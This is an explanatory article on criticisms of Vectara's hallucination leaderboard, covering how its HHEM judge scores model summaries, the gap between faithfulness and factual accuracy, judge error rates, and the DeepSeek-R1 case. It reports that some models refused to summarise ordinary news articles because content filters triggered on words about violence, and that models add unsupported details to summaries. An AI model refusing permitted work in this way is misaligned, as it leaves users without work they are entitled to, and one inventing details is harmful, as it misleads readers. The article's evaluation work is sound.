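# Criticisms of Vectara's hallucination leaderboard and the company's responses

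## How the leaderboard turns summaries into a ranking

Vectara sells businesses search and question-answering systems that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also sells tools that detect when a model has made something up. Since November 2023 it has published a leaderboard, a public table that ranks language models by how often their summaries of a text contain statements the text does not support. The table includes models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and many smaller developers. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, a comparison of the company's own detectors, many organisations rely on the ranking to find the models least likely to hallucinate.

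A language model hallucinates when it makes up information in reply to a question or an instruction. Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, the post that launched the leaderboard, called this arguably the biggest barrier to everyday use of the new models, and recalled a lawyer who had cited court cases that ChatGPT invented. Simon Hughes wrote the post and died the month it was published. In a guest post for Hugging Face (2024), a site where developers share models, Vectara explained that it had named its scoring model the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) after him.

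The leaderboard also had a commercial purpose. Vectara announced in the launch post that it would build HHEM's scores into its own product, and that it wanted to develop summarising models that hallucinate less than the OpenAI models it was then offering its customers. In August 2025 one of Vectara's own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth on the leaderboard with a hallucination rate of 0.9%, on a test that the company had designed and scored with its own classifier.

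### Faithful is not the same as true

A chatbot answers a closed-book question from what it learned in training, with no document supplied. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search first fetches relevant documents, and the model answers from those. Vectara sells RAG, and its argument for testing summaries is that once the search has found the right text, the model's remaining job is to read that text and report it without adding anything.

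Faithfulness, which researchers also call factual consistency, means that a text says only what its source supports, whether or not the source is true. It differs from factual accuracy, which means that a statement is true, whatever text the model was given.

An example from the launch post shows the difference between faithfulness and factual accuracy. Vectara gave PaLM Chat, a Google model of the time, a single sentence identifying Veeru Devgan as an Indian stunt and action choreographer and film director. PaLM Chat repeated the sentence and added that Devgan was the father of the actor Ajay Devgn, which is true, and that he directed the film *Zakhm*, which is false (Mahesh Bhatt did). Neither addition is in the source sentence, so both are unfaithful. If the source had wrongly called Devgan a violinist, a summary repeating the mistake would have been faithful.

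In the first README (the description page of the code repository) for its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara gave two reasons for testing summaries instead of testing factual accuracy directly. First, nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data each model was trained on, so an outsider can't tell whether that data covered the answer to an arbitrary question. Second, a judge that could spot any false statement without a reference text would need information about nearly everything, so building one would amount to solving the hallucination problem first. With the source available, the judge only has to compare two texts. Vectara also called the summary test "a good analogue" for how truthful the models are overall.

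### One article, from prompt to percentage

Another of the launch post's examples is a short news item. It reports only that a search of a warehouse near Ashbourne turned up plants on a Saturday morning, that police described "an elaborate grow house", and that they arrested a man in his late 40s at the scene.

Vectara sends the passage to each model in a fixed prompt, through the developer's public API or a hosting service, or runs the model itself. In the 2023 prompt, Vectara told the model that it was a chat bot that must stick to the text of the passage, and asked it for a concise summary covering the core pieces of information. By 2025 Vectara also reported setting the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word each time instead of drawing at random, so repeating the test gives much the same summaries.

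PaLM's one-sentence summary of the Ashbourne item correctly reported the arrest, the man's age and the warehouse. But it described the plants as cannabis, which is a sensible guess from the words "grow house". It also added an estimated value of £100,000, which has no basis in the passage.

HHEM, a classifier, then takes the passage and the summary together and returns only a number between 0 and 1. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the announcement of a later release, defines 0 as very likely a hallucination and 1 as very consistent with the source. The first HHEM was a small language model with 184 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network; large models have many billions). Vectara had trained it further to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source, drawing on earlier research into factual consistency.

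Vectara has defended using an automatic judge since the start. It conceded in the first README that people could label the summaries, but said this would be a one-off effort that would be out of date as soon as the next model appeared and that outsiders could not rerun. It also argued that detecting hallucinations is much easier than building a model free of them, and that a classifier can stand in for human raters if its judgements correlate highly with theirs. In 2024 it objected to using a large model such as GPT-4 as the judge, saying that this is slow and expensive and risks an "echo chamber" in which one language model assesses the output of a similar one. It reported that HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card to process a text of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), while RAGAS, an evaluation tool, took up to 35 seconds running on GPT-4.

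According to its current description of the method, Vectara then counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as one hallucination, however low the score and however many errors the summary contains. A summary at 0.49 counts the same as one at 0.02, while a summary at 0.51 doesn't count as a hallucination. PaLM's sentence on Ashbourne, with two additions, therefore counts the same as PaLM Chat's paragraph on Devgan, with its invented family relations and film credits.

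Some models return no summary. In 2023 this happened mostly because words in ordinary news stories, about violence for example, set off content filters. Vectara takes such refusals out before it calculates the hallucination rate, along with very short replies, and reports them in a separate column. The two main figures are therefore

$$\text{answer rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{articles for which the model gave a real summary}}{\text{all articles}}$$

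$$\text{hallucination rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{counted summaries with an HHEM score below 0.5}}{\text{counted summaries}}$$

Suppose a model receives 1,000 articles, refuses 50 of them, and writes 38 summaries that score below 0.5. Its answer rate is 95%. If all 950 of its summaries count, its hallucination rate is 38 out of 950, or 4%. The table also shows 100 minus the hallucination rate, in a column that Vectara first labelled "Accuracy" and later renamed "Factual Consistency Rate", which describes the measure much better.

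The meaning of "counted" in the second formula has changed. In 2023 Vectara counted only the documents that every model in the table had summarised, 831 out of 1,000, so it scored them all on the same texts. GPT-4 came first with 3.0%, or about 25 bad summaries, and PaLM had 12.1%, or about 100. Vectara now calculates each model's rate on whichever articles that model summarised, so the denominators can differ between models.

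### Three versions of the test

Vectara has rebuilt the leaderboard twice under the same name.

| Version | Judge | Articles | Summaries counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | HHEM-1.0, 184 million parameters, input limit of 512 tokens | About 1,000, mostly news | The 831 documents that every model summarised |
| 2024 | HHEM-2.1, able to score texts of up to 4,096 tokens | About 1,000, mostly news | 831 documents, by the same rule |
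| November 2025 | Vectara's commercial HHEM, later listed as HHEM-2.3 | Over 7,700, up to 32,000 tokens, from ten fields | All articles that the model in question summarised |

The 2024 revision replaced the judge but kept the same task. Vectara illustrated the difference with a summary of a passage about the film *Boyhood*. The summary named a director and two writers, none of whom the passage mentions. It had passed under the open version of HHEM-1.0 with a nearly perfect score of 0.9788, but it failed under HHEM-2.1 with a score of 0.2576.

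Changing the judge had a large effect on the ranking. In the August 2025 README of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, several models have the same answer rate and average summary length, to the decimal, as in the first table. Vectara had evidently kept their old summaries and scored them again. The hallucination rate of Anthropic's Claude 2 rose from 8.5% to 17.4% and that of Meta's Llama 2 7B from 5.6% to 11.3%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell from 3.5% to 1.9%. A hallucination rate from this leaderboard is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the judge produced it.

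The same README still gives 831 as the number of documents that every model summarised. By then the table had grown from 12 models to about 160, and two of the added models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen2.5-Max, had each left more than a tenth of the documents unsummarised. The overlap is unlikely to have come out at exactly 831 again, so Vectara had probably either fixed the set in 2023 or never revised the sentence.

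By that summer, the top models' hallucination rates were also bunched near zero. AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B led with 0.6%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 0.7%. On 831 documents, that is about five bad summaries against six, so one HHEM classification separated first place from second. Vectara gave this clustering as a reason for starting over.

Awadallah and Mendelevitch presented the replacement collection in November 2025 in *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. It has 7,731 articles, of which Vectara classes 3,792 as low complexity and 3,939 as high complexity. The low-complexity articles include a first-person news feature about panic attacks, and the high-complexity ones include a text from an electronic device's reference manual that explains which input pins determine how the device starts up. The articles cover technology, stocks, sports,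 science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business.

Vectara also rewrote the prompt. It now tells the model not to infer anything or use its internal knowledge, to keep the summary within 20% of the original's length, and to match the passage's tone. It also supplies a set sentence for refusals, "I am unable to summarize this text." Vectara describes the new wording as only slightly different from the old, but the change matters in a case like Ashbourne. The 2023 prompt required the model to stick to the text, which perhaps left room for the guess "cannabis", while the new instruction "Do not infer" rules it out.

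The new leaderboard is also harder for outsiders to check. Vectara published the documents and summaries behind the first one, so anyone could compare a summary with its source and dispute the score. It keeps the new articles private. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's catalogue entry on the repository, says this is to prevent overfitting, where models become good at the particular test texts but not at the task. The commercial model that judges the summaries is also closed. Outsiders can download HHEM-2.1-Open, a free, related model, but its scores may differ from the official ones.

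When the new table launched, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led it with a hallucination rate of 3.3%, and rates were generally higher than on the old articles. DEV.co names HHEM-2.3 as the judge and dates the repository's latest update to 11 May 2026.

Critics object to this procedure at four places:

- **The task.** Vectara tests whether a model summarises a supplied text faithfully, and many readers take the result as a measure of reliability in general.
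- **The judge.** HHEM decides what counts as a hallucination, and HHEM makes mistakes.
- **The answers counted.** Refusals leave the calculation, and a summary that copies its source or contains very little can still score well.
- **The articles.** Their length, difficulty and subject affect the rates, and since November 2025 only Vectara can see them.

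## Whether faithful summaries show that a model is reliable in general

In a May 2025 New Scientist article, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that a test based on summarising text gives no indication of how often a model's output is wrong when people use it for other tasks. The lawyer in Vectara's launch post, for example, had asked ChatGPT for precedents without supplying any documents, so a score for faithfulness to a document would have been little help.

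Bender also argued that language models aren't designed specifically to summarise. They repeatedly predict a likely next word and don't process a text to work out what information it contains. This second point is weaker, because a tester can count the errors in a summary without settling whether the model understood anything. The first point is logically right, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether summary scores predict errors elsewhere. They could, if models that stick to a text also tend to get their facts right.

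The word "hallucination" is part of the trouble. *HalluLens*, a paper by Bang and colleagues for the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), separates hallucination from factuality. It defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the prompt or the training data, and factuality as agreement with established knowledge about the world. A model that names last year's prime minister because its training data ended last year has made a factual error, but it hasn't hallucinated. PaLM Chat's remark about Veeru Devgan's son was true but unsupported by the text the model was summarizing, so it was a hallucination but not a factual error.

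In these terms, Vectara tests consistency with the prompt, not consistency with the training data or factuality. Other testers now assess factuality and faithfulness separately. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* reports testing 37 Chinese and American models for "factual" and "faithful" hallucination as separate categories. Google's FACTS benchmark, the subject of Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, scores recalled knowledge separately from faithfulness to a document.

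### How others have read the ranking

Tom's Hardware covered the first table in 2023 under the headline "AI Models Ranked By Hallucinations: ChatGPT is Best, Palm-Chat Needs to Sober Up". The headline doesn't mention summaries, but the article does, judging by the apparent copy in 3DTested's *AI Models Ranked By Hallucinations*. It quotes Vectara's prompt and says that PaLM Chat's 27% makes its "factual summaries of reference material" unreliable at best. Tom's Hardware also wonders whether GPT-4, the top model, could have kept Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, the law firm that cited invented court cases, out of trouble. Vectara's test provides no evidence about whether GPT-4 would have invented the cases too.

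The technology news site SiliconANGLE gave a general hallucination rate of "3% to 10% of queries". Vectara's README of November 2023 listed rates from 3.0% to 27.2%, with ten of the twelve models between 3.0% and 9.4% and two Google models above that. So SiliconANGLE's figure could be Vectara's with the two worst models left out, although Vectara didn't give that range in the README. The word "queries" is a bigger problem than the numbers, because Vectara measured hallucinations only in summaries, and people send chatbots many other kinds of queries.

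Scholars have also drawn broader conclusions from the leaderboard than it supports. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, cites Vectara as evidence that even the best AI tools have a baseline of false output above zero, "regardless of how they are used". But Vectara counts unsupported statements, some of which are true, and it tests only summarization. The article also cites Kalai and Vempala for this claim. They proved that language models meeting a certain statistical condition must sometimes generate false facts. Their proof better supports a claim about a baseline, but it doesn't measure every use either.

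It's quite plausible that every current model makes some errors in every kind of use. The leaderboard just can't establish it.

### Vectara's argument for the summary test

Vectara has given readers some encouragement to treat faithful summaries as a sign that a model is reliable in general. It justified the summary test partly on practical grounds, then made a much larger claim about what the results mean. Its argument has four steps, some stronger than others.

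Vectara says closed-book answers are impossible to check because outsiders don't know what a model learned from. By August 2025 it had added a reply to readers who suggested testing models on a list of well-known facts. Vectara answered that without the training data, a tester can't be sure whether a model is drawing on something it has seen or guessing. It added that "well known" has no clear definition and that most models recall such facts easily. In Vectara's experience, which it calls "admittedly subjective", most hallucinations concern facts that are rarely discussed or on which the model has seen conflicting information.

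*HalluLens* distinguishes between whether an answer is consistent with the training data and whether it is correct, and Vectara's argument applies only to the first. An outsider often can't check consistency, as Vectara says, but can check correctness by asking a question with a known answer. A wrong drug dose is the same problem for a user whether the model guessed it or learned it from a bad web page. Bang and colleagues also partly worked around the missing training data by taking questions from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly train on, and by asking about things that don't exist, which the model should say it doesn't know.

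The complaint about easy facts is an argument against easy questions. A tester can choose obscure ones.

A summary can be checked against its supplied source, which is a good reason to start with summaries. But this doesn't show that a model's errors in summaries resemble its errors in other tasks.

RAG systems work much like summarisers. In both READMEs, Vectara gives Bing Chat and Google's chat integration as examples and calls the leaderboard a good indicator of accuracy in such systems. But a RAG system must also find the passage that answers the question, combine documents that may disagree, and detect when none of them contains the answer. If the search retrieves an outdated page, an answer that is faithful to it can be wrong.

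Vectara seems to accept that summaries test only part of a model's reliability. In August 2025, it was planning a leaderboard for citation accuracy, because it had noticed models attributing statements to the wrong search result. It also planned to test other RAG tasks, such as summarising several documents together, and to add languages, since its judge handled only English. Vectara's paper on its own rankings, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, presents a second leaderboard that adds question answering and writing text from structured data.

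Vectara calls the summary task "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". It argues that a model is unlikely to hallucinate only while summarising. Many tasks require a model to transform information faithfully, such as writing an email that covers a list of points. Vectara also expects a model that departs from the passage to struggle with other instructions, because it has already failed to follow one.

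That works reasonably well for the email, but not for a closed-book question, which supplies no points to depart from. The main risks there are that the model doesn't know the answer and that it doesn't admit this, and summarising doesn't test for either. To support the word "overall", Vectara would need to show that models with low hallucination rates on summaries also make fewer errors on other tasks, and neither README contains such data.

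### What Vectara changed in its wording

Vectara made its description more careful between November 2023 and August 2025. Besides renaming the "Accuracy" column, it changed "summarization accuracy" to "summarization factual consistency rate" in its account of the method, but left "accuracy" in the formula for the hallucination rate. In 2023 Vectara invited others to use its judge to evaluate and improve their own models. By 2025 it suggested using the judge as "one of many LLM quality scores".

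The list of frequently asked questions changed more. The 2023 version had five questions, and the only limitation Vectara conceded in it was that the leaderboard didn't measure the quality of summaries. By August 2025 the list also included several direct criticisms. Vectara replied "Agreed" to the objection that the test doesn't measure all the ways a model can hallucinate, and called its method a starting point. It answered "I totally agree" to another reader, who called the test a good start but far from definitive. When a third criticism said that a model could beat the test by copying the source, Vectara wrote that "we do not recommend using this as a standalone metric", and advised running it alongside tests of summary quality and question answering.

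This is good advice, and by giving it Vectara concedes most of what Bender said. If the score showed how truthful a model is overall, users would have much less need to test the accuracy of its answers separately. Yet the "good analogue" sentence stayed in the README unchanged, a few paragraphs above the advice.

Vectara's announcement of the new leaderboard in November 2025 returned to the broader language. It opens by calling the leaderboard a tool for comparing the "factuality" of language models, describes hallucinating as generating "factually incorrect information", and ends by promising insight into the models' "reliability across real-world scenarios". In between, Vectara does limit the claim to RAG and related uses, and the test it describes still measures consistency with a passage, but a reader could easily miss the difference between that and factual accuracy. The 2025 paper on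 Vectara's rankings uses a more accurate name for what the company measures, "LLM faithfulness in RAG".

### The same models without a source text

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a closed-book test of many of the same models, which get no document to work from. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An automated question writer derived its 6,000 questions, on 42 topics, from academic and industry sources. The test rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but a model can say that it doesn't know without penalty.

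Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", but it isn't the same quantity as Vectara's. Vectara divides the bad summaries by all the summaries it counts. Artificial Analysis leaves the correct answers out of the denominator:

$$\text{AA-Omniscience hallucination rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

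This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gets the other 100 wrong. Its rate is 100%. A second model answers 100 correctly, gets 90 wrong and declines the remaining 810, so its rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%. The two models gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the first was much more useful because it answered nine times as many questions correctly.

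Comparing a 3% rate from Vectara with a 75% rate from Artificial Analysis therefore shows nothing by itself. Readers can instead compare how the two tests rank the models, and can convert the Artificial Analysis rate into a share of all questions by multiplying it by the share that the model didn't answer correctly. The table does this for seven models. The Vectara figures come from its November 2025 launch post, which gives exact rates for only two of the models. The Artificial Analysis figures come from *AA-Omniscience* as it stood in March 2026.

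| Model | Vectara: hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience: correct answers | AA-Omniscience: hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience: wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 18% | 75% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | "not far behind" 3.3% | 28% | 81% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 32% | 47% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | Over 10% | 41% | 64% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | Over 10% | 41% | 82% | 49% |
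| gpt-oss-120B | Over 10% | 22% | 91% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 56% | 91% | 40% |

Where Artificial Analysis tested a model at several settings, the table uses the setting with the most reasoning, which Vectara may not have used. The DeepSeek figures are for the experimental version of V3.2, the only one available in November 2025.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the top model on Vectara's leaderboard, got 62% of the closed-book questions wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about half as many wrong, though its hallucination rate on summaries was at least three times as high. Of the five models with hallucination rates above 10% on Vectara's leaderboard, four gave fewer wrong answers than either of the two models near the top. The fifth, gpt-oss-120B, gave the most wrong answers of all.

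Gemini 3 Pro does worse than Flash-Lite on Artificial Analysis's own rate, 91% against 75%, which is consistent with Vectara's ordering. But this rate covers only questions a model doesn't know the answer to. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always answered those anyway, though it faced far fewer of them because it knew three times as many answers. Whether that makes it more or less "truthful" than Flash-Lite depends on what "truthful" means, and a summarization score can't settle that.

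Seven models is a small sample, but Vectara's older table allows a few comparisons with exact figures. In August 2025 it gave a hallucination rate of 3.7% for Google's small Gemma 3 4B and 4.5% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference of about six summaries out of 831. The gap was much larger when they answered questions without a source text. Gemma had the highest hallucination rate of any model that Artificial Analysis listed, 99%, and answered 91% of all questions incorrectly. Claude's rate was 41%, and it answered 32% of all questions incorrectly. Among OpenAI's models, o3-mini at its high setting had a rate of 0.8% on Vectara's table and o3 had 6.8%, but without a source text o3-mini answered 62% of all questions incorrectly and o3 54%.

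A small model can evidently learn to stay close to a passage without knowing much about the world. That may be enough for a company whose system always supplies the right document, in which case Vectara's table is the more relevant of the two. These figures don't rule out a weak correlation across all the models that both companies have tested. But they are hard to reconcile with calling summary faithfulness "a good analogue" for overall truthfulness, since a reader who used the summary ranking to choose a model for closed-book questions could easily end up with one of the worst.

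AA-Omniscience is also narrow, because it tests recall without supplying documents. Its hallucination rate is no better than Vectara's as a general ranking. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revision that removed questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon is second, at 11%. Yet Carbon has the highest net score, which weighs correct answers against wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues concluded from their first results that where knowledge matters, people should choose a model for the particular use rather than by its general performance. Vectara had already reached much the same practical conclusion in its advice against a standalone metric.

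## Errors of the model that does the judging

Every hallucination rate on the leaderboard is calculated from HHEM's decisions, so its mistakes carry over into the ranking. An undated issue of the AI newsletter The Prompt, *Hallucination Leaderboard: Is it hallucinating?*, complains that Vectara has one language model judge others while giving little detail about how the judge works. Readers therefore can't tell whether the judge's decisions match a person's.

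Vectara defends its use of HHEM by arguing that human labels soon go out of date and that spotting a hallucination is easier than never producing one. This is reasonable, but HHEM is a good proxy for human raters only "so long as" its judgements correlate highly with theirs. Vectara and its academic partners have since published the data needed to test this correlation.

### How often HHEM agrees with people

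In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Manveer Singh Tamber of the University of Waterloo and colleagues, most of them at Vectara, ran HHEM and other judges on four collections of summaries that people had already labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of unfaithful summaries that the judge flags) and specificity (the share of faithful summaries that it passes). If most summaries are faithful, a judge that passed everything would score high on plain accuracy but only 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as guessing.

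| Collection | Who wrote the summaries | HHEM-1.0-Open | HHEM-2.1-Open | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | Summarising models from before ChatGPT | 78.9% | 76.6% | 80.4% |
| RAGTruth | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral | 53.4% | 64.4% | 85.1% |
| TofuEval (meetings) | GPT-3.5 and other chat models | 56.5% | 69.4% | 81.6% |
| FaithBench | Ten models current in 2024 | 50.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% |

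The GPT-4o column shows results for the prompt that gave GPT-4o its best average. HHEM-2.1-Open did best on the oldest summaries, which least resemble those on the leaderboard. It reached only 64.4% on RAGTruth, although Vectara had trained it on another part of that collection. With 110 million parameters, it was the smallest judge in the comparison, but it beat several larger ones.

HHEM is a fixed classifier, so its errors stay the same until Vectara releases a new version, an advantage these figures don't capture. By contrast, when Vectara tested GPT-4 as a judge in 2024, it found the model's precision (the share of its flags that are right) and sensitivity nearly swapped compared with an earlier published test. Vectara suspected that OpenAI had updated the model between the two tests.

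The commercial versions are better than the open model. When Vectara compared the two on RAGTruth summaries, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated ones at every article length, while HHEM-2.1-Open never caught more than 37.7%. The open model gave the typical hallucinated summary a score of 0.643 or higher, above the 0.5 cut-off for counting a summary as consistent. But on the shorter meeting transcripts in TofuEval, HHEM-2.3 caught only 58.6%. Vectara, which sells HHEM-2.3, made these measurements itself and published them in a post that ends by offering a free trial.

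### The disputed articles in FaithBench

The worst figure in the table, 52.6%, comes from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which people labeled 750 summaries, one by each of ten models for each of 75 articles. The articles and summaries came from Vectara's leaderboard. To avoid having people label obvious cases, the study included only articles for which five automatic judges, including HHEM-2.1-Open, disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries.

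Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then marked the unsupported phrases. They called a phrase unwanted if the article contradicted it or it had no basis at all, benign if it was missing from the article but supported by world knowledge or sound reasoning, and questionable if people could reasonably disagree about it. Agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance, but after discussion it reached 0.749 for the clear categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

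A test built this way is hard for HHEM. When five judges split, some of them must be wrong, and the test leaves out the easy summaries that all five got right. Tamber and colleagues warn that the judges used to pick the articles may score worse on them as a result. So 52.6% doesn't mean that HHEM is guessing on an ordinary news story. Every other judge did badly too. Bao and colleagues, who grouped the labels slightly differently, got 52.0% for the open HHEM-2.1, 55.3% for the commercial one and 62.3% for the best method they tried.

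Still, these articles are part of the leaderboard, so errors on them count towards the ranking. The annotators found an unwanted hallucination in 30 of GPT-4o's 75 summaries (40%). In 2025 the leaderboard gave GPT-4o a hallucination rate of 1.5%, or about 12 bad summaries out of 831. If the table still used the same GPT-4o summaries, the annotators had found more than twice as many clear hallucinations in 75 articles as HHEM flagged in the whole test. In that case, GPT-4o's true rate would be around 3% even if all its other summaries were free of hallucinations.

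Bao and colleagues counted a summary as unwanted if even one annotator did. This strict rule makes little difference, since across all ten models it gives 424 unwanted summaries, compared with 396 under the majority rule that Tamber and colleagues used.

HHEM's errors here are mostly missed hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues also report an F1 score, a second measure of accuracy, and the two figures together imply that HHEM-2.1-Open flagged fewer than one in ten of the unwanted hallucinations in FaithBench.

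### The same summaries under a new judge

Vectara changed its judge in 2024 and rescored some of its old summaries, which allows another test that needs no human labels. For six of the twelve original models, the answer rates and average lengths in the November 2023 and August 2025 READMEs match exactly.

| Model | Answer rate, both years | Average length in words, both years | Rate under HHEM-1.0 | Rate under HHEM-2.1 |
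|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 81.1 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.6% | 84.1 | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.9% | 84.9 | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.6% | 119.9 | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.8% | 82.1 | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude 2 | 99.3% | 87.5 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

Where Vectara did collect new summaries, their average length changed. PaLM's went from 36.2 words to 86.6, although Vectara lists the same model identifier in both years. Six exact matches in length can't plausibly be a coincidence. A different selection of documents is also an unlikely explanation, since it would have had to double Claude 2's hallucination rate while cutting GPT-4's by two-fifths.

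Changing the judge from HHEM-1.0 to HHEM-2.1 raised the number of Claude 2 summaries flagged as hallucinated from about 71 to about 145, out of 831 documents. The two versions must have classified at least 74 summaries differently, and one of them was wrong each time.

The older judge was probably the one in error in most cases, because HHEM-2.1-Open matches human judgments more often on three of the four collections above. Vectara's *Boyhood* example, in which only the newer judge detected the unsupported credits, also suggests this, though Vectara chose it to advertise the new version.

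The gaps between models also depend on the judge. Claude 2's measured hallucination rate was nearly three times GPT-4's under the first judge and nearly ten times under the second. GPT-4's rate fell and Claude 2's rose, which can happen even if the new judge is better by the same amount on every model, because fewer false alarms lower the small rates and fewer missed hallucinations raise the large ones. The rescoring casts more doubt on the size of the gaps than on the order of the six models, in which only Llama 2 7B and 13B swapped places.

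### What an imperfect judge does to small rates

A judge that is right most of the time can still distort the results badly when hallucinations are rare. The rate it reports is

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Suppose a hypothetical judge has 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and a model hallucinates in 2% of its summaries. Out of 1,000 summaries, the judge flags 12 of the 20 that contain hallucinations and about 20 of the 980 that don't. The model's reported rate is then 3.2%, and most of the flagged summaries contain no hallucination.

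Suppose a second model hallucinates in 40 of 1,000 summaries, or 4%. The judge catches 24 of those 40 and wrongly flags about 19 of the other 960, so the reported rate is 4.3%. A reader who sees only 3.2% for the first model and 4.3% for the second can't tell that the second hallucinates twice as often.

In general, the gap that the judge measures between two models is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. That factor is 58% here, and it would be 29% with the 64.4% balanced accuracy that HHEM-2.1-Open had on RAGTruth.

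If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every model, its errors shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order. But suppose it wrongly flags 3% of the first model's good summaries instead of 2%, perhaps because that model paraphrases more. The model's reported rate then rises from 3.2% to 4.1%, almost as much as if it had started hallucinating twice as often. The Prompt also suggested that the test might penalise detailed, reworded summaries.

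The invented figures are close to Vectara's own results for HHEM-2.3 on the shorter TofuEval meetings, which work out at 59% sensitivity and 97% specificity. But the invented figures can't apply to the top of the August 2025 table, because a judge that wrongly flags 2% of good summaries would give even a perfect model a rate of about 2%, not 0.6%. False alarms must have been rarer there, so missed hallucinations are the bigger concern. On the new leaderboard, where the best rate at launch was 3.3%, both kinds of error could matter.

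### True additions and the case of DeepSeek-R1

The Prompt also asked what happens when a model adds something true. If the article mentions only Madrid and the summary has "Madrid, capital of Spain", the addition is a hallucination by Vectara's definition, because the article doesn't support it. In FaithBench's terms, it is a benign hallucination.

Benign hallucinations can change a ranking a great deal, as happened with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. HHEM gave it a hallucination rate of 14.3%, against 3.9% for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports a cross-check using the method of Google's FACTS benchmark, which uses large language models as judges. Vectara averaged the verdicts of two judges at a time, drawn from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

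| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

All the judges rank R1 behind V3, but the gap is far smaller without HHEM. Of the two OpenAI models, HHEM ranks GPT-4o higher, while all three pairs of language models rank o1 higher. Vectara noticed this and suggested that HHEM "may be better" at catching hallucinations, but said the question needed more work.

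Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, offers a better explanation, which is that R1 "overhelps" by adding details the source doesn't give. Given a line about the programme *Weekly Idol* and its hosts, R1 called the show South Korean. It described the film *Rio* as animated, and added "COVID-19" to its summary of a passage that gave only case numbers and a date. It also identified the plants found near Ashbourne as cannabis, as PaLM had done in 2023.

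To check this, Vectara selected 50 articles for which HHEM had passed the summary by one model, R1 or V3, and flagged the other's, and asked five people to label both. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. The hallucinations were benign in 33 of R1's summaries and 7 of V3's, which left 13 R1 summaries and 12 V3 summaries with harmful hallucinations.

Vectara concedes that its way of choosing the sample may have inflated the benign share, so these proportions can't be assumed to hold for the full 14.3%. The choice of sample also weakens Vectara's argument that HHEM is the better judge because it agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries, while a language model with a simple prompt agreed on 14%. A judge that flagged every R1 summary in this sample would have agreed with them on 92%.

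The low rates from the language models could therefore reflect a different standard as much as poor detection, since these models mostly accept benign additions that HHEM flags. HHEM applies the standard Vectara announced, which suits a law firm or hospital that wants to be able to trace everything in a summary to the document. However, R1's 14.3% rate is not the share of its summaries that contain something false.

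Vectara's own researchers also apply the standard inconsistently. In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues counted benign additions as acceptable when they scored the judge models, so HHEM's score fell when it flagged additions that it should flag under the leaderboard's stated standard.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues acknowledged the "effectiveness limitations" of existing judges, including HHEM, and proposed a replacement called FaithJudge. It uses a large language model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. Along with the article and the summary to be judged, the prompt contains other models' summaries of the same article, the phrases in them that human annotators marked as hallucinations, and short notes explaining why. The judge can then detect a mistake that another model has already made with the same article.

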